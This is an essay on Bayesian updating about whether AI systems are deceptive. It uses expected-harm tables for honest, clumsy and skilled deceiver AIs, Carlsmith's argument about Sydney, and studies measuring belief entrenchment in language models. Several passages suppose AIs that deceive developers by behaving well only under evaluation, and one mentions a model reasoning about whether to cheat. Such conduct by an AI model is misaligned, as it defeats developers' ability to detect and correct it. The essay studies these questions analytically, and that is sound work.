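Another of Yudkowsky's readers took "ominous" to mean that the expected harm from leaving Japanese Americans where they were had gone up. On this reading, Warren could accept that a fifth column had become slightly less probable. But any fifth column that did exist would be far more dangerous, so the overall danger could still have increased.

Some of Warren's testimony supports this. He said that organised sabotage during an air raid could set back the war effort far more than Pearl Harbor had. Expected harm obeys the same averaging rule as probability, so if finding no sabotage raises it, finding some must lower it. Warren seems to have accepted this, since he believed that minor sabotage would have alerted the authorities in time to prevent the major attack.

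But Warren spoke of the disaster as certain, not as a small risk to be weighed. He said the Axis powers had "unquestionably" planned sabotage for California and that the day of reckoning was "bound to come". Someone who argues from expected harm can admit that the disaster is improbable, but then has to estimate its probability.

They also have to count the harm done by acting. Warren worried about hardship during the move and about speculators who bought the evacuees' belongings cheaply, but he thought no good citizen should object to losing some rights in wartime. The commission described the policy's harms, including homes and businesses sold or abandoned, years behind barbed wire and the stigma of suspected disloyalty. If there was no fifth column, removal inflicted all of these harms on innocent people, when doing nothing would have caused none.

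The government also had less harmful options. Hoover recommended registering enemy aliens, watching suspects, and arresting people only when there was evidence against them individually. Removal was justified only if the extra protection it gave over these measures outweighed the extra harm. If Japan's agents were mostly white, removing Japanese Americans would have added very little protection.

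Warren later said that he deeply regretted the removal order and his testimony in favour of it, because the order conflicted with American ideas of freedom and the rights of citizens. That objection would apply even if his estimate of the danger had been right.

### Expected harm from an AI

The same calculation is more useful for an AI because developers can choose precautions that don't punish anyone. In the example, an AI is equally likely to be honest, a clumsy deceiver or a skilled deceiver, and the test catches every clumsy deceiver and nothing else. Suppose that without precautions, an honest AI causes no harm, a clumsy deceiver causes 1 unit of harm and a skilled deceiver causes 10.

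| Kind of AI | Harm if developers do nothing | Prior | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Clumsy deceiver | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skilled deceiver | 10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Probability of deception** | | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| **Expected harm** | | 3.67 | 5 | 1 |

Before the test, the expected harm is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10, or 3.67. After a clean result, it is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10, or 5. A flag identifies the AI as a clumsy deceiver, so it lowers the expected harm to 1. Weighting these by the chance of each result gives

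2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 1 = 3.67,

which is the starting value. This has to happen because expected harm is a sum of probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed amount of harm. Each probability averages back to its prior, so the sum does too.

The amounts of harm assume that the developers do nothing in response to the test, because these amounts have to stay the same whatever it finds. In practice, developers would retrain or restrict an AI they had caught deceiving them. That would lower the harm further, but the further reduction would come from their actions rather than from what they learned.

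A clean result can reasonably change a decision here. Suppose holding the AI back would cause 4 units of harm, whichever kind it is. Without a test, the developers should release it, because the expected harm from release is only 3.67. After a clean result, the expected harm from release rises to 5, so they should hold it back, even though they are now less confident that it is deceptive.

The same figures imply that they should release an AI that had failed, since a clumsy deceiver would cause only 1 unit of harm. That sounds perverse, and anyone who rejects it probably thinks clumsy deceivers do more harm than this. But a developer who says that a clean result increases the danger has to regard a flag as evidence of less danger, as Warren did with minor sabotage.

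The test is still worth running, because the developers expect to lose 3 units with it (2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1), compared with 3.67 if they release the AI untested.

### How much depends on the skilled deceiver

The rise from 3.67 to 5 depends on the prior for a skilled deceiver and the harm it would do, both of which the developers chose before the test. The next table varies these two numbers and keeps the harm from a clumsy deceiver at 1.

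| Prior: honest, clumsy, skilled | Harm from a skilled deceiver | Expected harm before the test | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 10 | 3.67 | 5 | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 10 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 100 | 5.15 | 5.88 | 1 |

A clean result lowers the probability of deception from 67% to 50% in the first two rows and from 20% to 6% in the last two. The expected harm may rise, fall or stay the same. It rises only if a flag would lower it. For this test, that means a clumsy deceiver must be less harmful than the AI was expected to be before the test.

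Let s and h be the priors for a skilled deceiver and an honest AI. A clean result raises the expected harm only if a skilled deceiver is more than (s + h)/s times as harmful as a clumsy one. This threshold is 2 with equal priors and 17 with the 5% prior.

The clean result does not change the odds between an honest AI and a skilled deceiver, and it gives no information about how much damage a skilled deceiver could do. A developer who assigns the skilled deceiver a harm of 1,000 can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, but she could have done this without running the test. Even in the first row, the skilled deceiver accounted for 3.33 of the 3.67 units of expected harm before the test, so most of the reason for caution already existed.

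More clean results from the same test leave the expected harm at 5, because the first one already ruled out the clumsy deceiver.

To defend the two numbers, developers need other evidence, such as how they trained the AI, whether similar models can recognise tests, and what the AI could access once in use. They can change some of these things, including the AI's access. If restricting it would cut the harm a skilled deceiver could do from 10 units to 2, the expected harm after a clean result would fall from 5 to 1. Developers wouldn't need to conclude that the AI is deceptive to justify the restriction, because a 50% chance would be enough.

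## Testing whether a reasoner lets every result count the same way

If a developer's suspicion rises from 30% to 40% after a clean result, whether she broke the rule depends on how a flag would have changed her suspicion, and the test didn't produce a flag. Other people can check her reasoning if she writes down, before the test, the probability of deception she would assign after each result, or if they have a record of many changes in her beliefs.

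### Writing down both results

She needs to write down only three numbers: her prior, her posterior after a flag and her posterior after a clean result. The prior must lie between the two posteriors. Together, the three numbers also determine how often she must expect a flag:

chance of a flag = (prior − posterior after a clean result) / (posterior after a flag − posterior after a clean result).

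In the main example, the prior is 30% and the posteriors are 72% after a flag and 16% after a clean result, so the reasoner must expect a flag 14/56 of the time, or 25%. Suppose she writes instead that a clean result would lower her suspicion only to 29%, while a flag would still raise it to 72%. She must then expect a flag only 1/43 of the time, or 2.3%. If the test has flagged a quarter of similar AIs, at least one of her numbers is probably wrong.

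She also has to explain any departure from the figures on her list, such as writing 16% for a clean result and then moving to 40% after seeing one.

A consistent list can still rest on false assumptions. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) points out that people with a mistaken model still expect their later beliefs to average out to their prior, because they don't question the model. A developer who believes her test catches 60% of deceptive AIs will write a consistent list even if the test actually catches 15%.

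### Carlsmith's charge

In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, accused some people of wanting "to have things both ways". He said they become much more worried when attempts to align AI fail, but learn nothing when they succeed. He thought this probably violated Bayesian reasoning. His example was Sydney, the nickname of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behaviour alarmed many people in 2023. He argued that anyone who became more worried because of Sydney should have become less worried when other chatbots turned out to be reasonable assistants.

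Carlsmith was discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He summarises its argument as starting from the premise that current methods will produce AIs with "a complex tangle of strange alien drives" that happen to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training and evaluation.

A defender of the book could answer him with this premise. If AIs with alien drives behave well in evaluations, they are almost as likely as any other AI to do so, and their good behaviour there is weak evidence. Whether this reply is consistent with the rule depends on how the defender treats bad behaviour. Taken strictly, the premise implies that AIs with alien drives will behave well when tested, so it gives no reason to expect misbehaviour like Sydney's. A defender who reads it this way should give Sydney little weight too, as should anyone who thinks present models differ too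 much from later ones for their behaviour to be informative.

The defender could also say that alien drives occasionally show in a model's behaviour. Suppose she gives a 50% probability that current methods produce such drives. She thinks a model has a 95% chance of behaving well throughout testing if it has them and a 99% chance if it doesn't. A well-behaved model then lowers her probability to 49%, and a badly behaved one raises it to 83%. She gives bad behaviour a 3% chance overall, so the small fall and the large rise, weighted by how likely each is, average out to her original 50%.

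With these figures, she can react strongly to Sydney and hardly at all to any single well-behaved model, but she can't ignore good models altogether. If models behave independently, about 39 good ones would cancel out one bad one. Models trained in similar ways probably aren't independent, so the true number could be larger.

Carlsmith finds the premise plausible. He showed a transcript in which a model kept repeating odd phrases about illusions and watchers while reasoning about whether to cheat. He thought it was reasonable to find this alien, but said that anyone who did should also count the cases in which AIs are straightforward and nice.

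He didn't name anyone who reasons the way he criticised, or give a record of their probabilities. In conversation, such people would be hard to distinguish from the consistent defender, because she would say a lot when Sydney raised her probability by 33 points and very little when a good model lowered it by one.

### Averaging the changes

The simplest way to check a record of beliefs is to average the changes, which should come to about zero. In the 30% example, a developer who responded to flags but ignored clean results would show an average rise of 10.5 points, because a flag has a 25% chance of occurring and raises the estimate by 42 points.

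Counting how often beliefs rise and fall isn't enough, as the example of the universal law showed. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes Bayesian learners who collect more data about something when their first impression is good. Most of them can end up with a lower opinion than they started with, but the average opinion stays the same, even though their beliefs determine how much data they collect. Developers who test an AI more heavily when they suspect it can therefore still use the average as a check.

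The record should also cover many separate questions, because someone who has grown steadily more worried about alignment might be biased or might have been learning that alignment is hard.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised a check for language models. They ask whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change, which it shouldn't if the martingale property holds. They fit a straight line to many changes of belief:

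change in belief = M × prior + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian reasoner should score zero. A positive score means beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, when the prior is higher, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, the average change from a prior of 80% would be 6 percentage points higher than from a prior of 20%.

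An initial candidate measure used only the direction of each change, which can be predictable even for a Bayesian, but its results looked random.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events, considered opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed after each step. Estimates from two human evaluators and three other models had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with GPT-4o's.

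When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.103 for the Reddit opinions, 0.086 for the paper decisions and 0.037 for the forecasts. These scores are for a single step, so the effect could build up over a long chain of reasoning. Debate seemed to help with forecasting, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

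Telling the models to question their own opinions barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Telling them to argue only for their existing belief raised it to 0.082. All three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning came from models given this last instruction, which is odd if the score measures stubbornness.

In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero. Step-by-step reasoning with a score of about 0.04 was associated with forecasts worse than always answering 50%. He et al. didn't establish the same link for the paper decisions, perhaps because reviewers' decisions are themselves unreliable.

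The experiments covered changes in a model's beliefs while it was thinking, not its response to new evidence from outside. A model could become entrenched in a belief while thinking and still respond correctly to a flag or a clean result.

### Movement and uncertainty

Economists have a different test, which works on people as well as algorithms. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian with the right prior, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

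In the 30% example, the figures are:

| Result | Chance | Posterior | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 25% | 72% | 0.1764 | 0.0084 |
| Clean result | 75% | 16% | 0.0196 | 0.0756 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0588 | 0.0588 |

A flag changes the developers' beliefs a lot but leaves them almost as uncertain as before, while a clean result changes their beliefs less and removes more uncertainty. The size of the change in belief and the reduction in uncertainty are equal only on average.

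The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Conservation of expected evidence implies that p − q averages to zero, so the whole expression does too. This holds for any kind of evidence, so a researcher can apply the test without knowing what the person saw or should have concluded.

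The test can sometimes expose bad reasoning in a single record. For a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, expected total movement is 0.25. Because movement is never negative, it can reach 5 at most 5% of the time. Twenty swings between 25% and 75% would reach 5. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same 5% bound holds for a threshold of about 2.07. With many records, they usually test whether the average difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is zero, and they recommend a total movement of at least 3 across them. Developers would need about 51 separate tests like the one in the table to expect that much movement.

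They applied the method to three sets of data:

| Source of the beliefs | Size of the record | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events | 593,218 beliefs from 3,408 people | 1.20 |
| An algorithm predicting baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
| Prices on Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 sporting events | 1.046 |

The volunteers changed their forecasts 20% more than what they learned justified. This seems to be a lasting trait, since people who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. The betting prices came closest to the rule, and removing very small bets reduced their ratio to 1.012.

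Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The study wasn't about AI, but if the same happened with AI tests whose clean results are weak evidence and whose flags are strong evidence, people would be too reassured by clean results and not alarmed enough by flags, which is the opposite of Carlsmith's complaint.

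### When the readings are noisy

Both tests can go wrong if researchers measure beliefs inaccurately. If one reading is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, so the belief will seem to have fallen even if it never changed. This adds apparent movement and lowers the Martingale Score, so a perfectly rational reasoner can seem to overreact.

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected the Martingale Score for noise in reported beliefs. To check the correction, they simulated a perfect Bayesian and added noise to the beliefs it reported. Its score was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because it would have lowered them.

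Akke and colleagues then used both tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results and chose again. After correction, the models still overreacted to the data, especially the first batch. The earlier study by He and colleagues found the opposite fault, but its models received no new data while reasoning. This difference in tasks may explain the different results, though the models also differed.

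### Which test would catch someone who ignores clean results?

Neither the Martingale Score nor the movement test is designed to detect the fault Carlsmith describes. A hypothetical developer updates correctly after a flag but ignores every clean result. Her test has the usual 60% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate, and she uses it on three groups of AIs, with priors of 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Prior | Average change in belief | Average movement minus fall in uncertainty |
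|---|---|---|
| 20% | +8 points | +0.048 |
| 50% | +12.5 points | 0 |
| 80% | +8 points | −0.048 |

If the groups are the same size, her Martingale Score is exactly zero, because her average change is the same at 20% as at 80%. Her upward drift goes into the equation's constant, which isn't part of the score. The movement test also misses the drift. It detects whether beliefs tend to move towards or away from 50%, and her drift moves them towards 50% when they start below it and away when they start above it, so the two effects cancel. At a prior of 50%, the test can never detect an error.

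The average change does reveal the problem, since her suspicion rises by 9.5 points per test. Augenblick and Rabin likewise note that other tests are better at detecting drift towards a particular answer. Researchers who want to check Carlsmith's charge should therefore report the average change in belief alongside the other two figures.

### Bias or a wrong model

A person can fail any of these tests while updating exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Their expected change in belief is zero according to their own probabilities, but the record of their updates depends on how often each result actually occurs.

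Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to events that happen 20% of the time and 70% to events that happen 80% of the time. She then learns the truth about all of them. Her beliefs fall by 10 points on average in the first group and rise by 10 in the second. If the groups are equally large, her Martingale Score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. She looks extremely entrenched, but she accepted every piece of evidence, and her mistake was starting with priors that were too cautious.

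The baseball algorithm may have a similar problem. It estimates a team's chances from roughly the previous ten years of games, so it will be wrong if the sport has changed. Another possible reason, according to Augenblick and Rabin, is that the algorithm uses a fact at one point in a game and disregards it later. They say their test measures the size of a departure from Bayesian updating but doesn't identify its cause.

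Averaging the changes doesn't solve this problem. Augenblick and Rabin simulated reasoners who updated correctly but started at 60% when the right prior was 50%. With 100 records, a test of the average change detected a violation 52% of the time. Someone whose worry about AI rises on average may also be updating correctly, but have started out too optimistic.

Distrust of a test can also look like bias. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses people who think their source of information may be unreliable. Suppose developers think there is an even chance that their test is broken and flags half of all AIs at random. They will raise their probability that an AI is deceptive from 30% to 44% after a flag and lower it to 21.6% after a clean result. They expect flags 37.5% of the time, which would make their average posterior 30%. If the test is in fact working normally, flags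 come only 25% of the time and the average is 27.2%. Their record then shows a drift towards trusting AIs, caused by too little trust in the test.

A written list of expected results helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a developer gives each of 100 AIs a 30% prior of being deceptive. She writes that she expects the test to flag a quarter of them, and that her posterior will be 72% after a flag and 16% after a clean result. If the test flags 40 AIs and she updates as planned, her average posterior is 38.4%, so her expected rates or her prior are probably wrong. If it flags 25 but she stays at 30% after the clean results, the fault is in how she updated, because she didn't follow her list.
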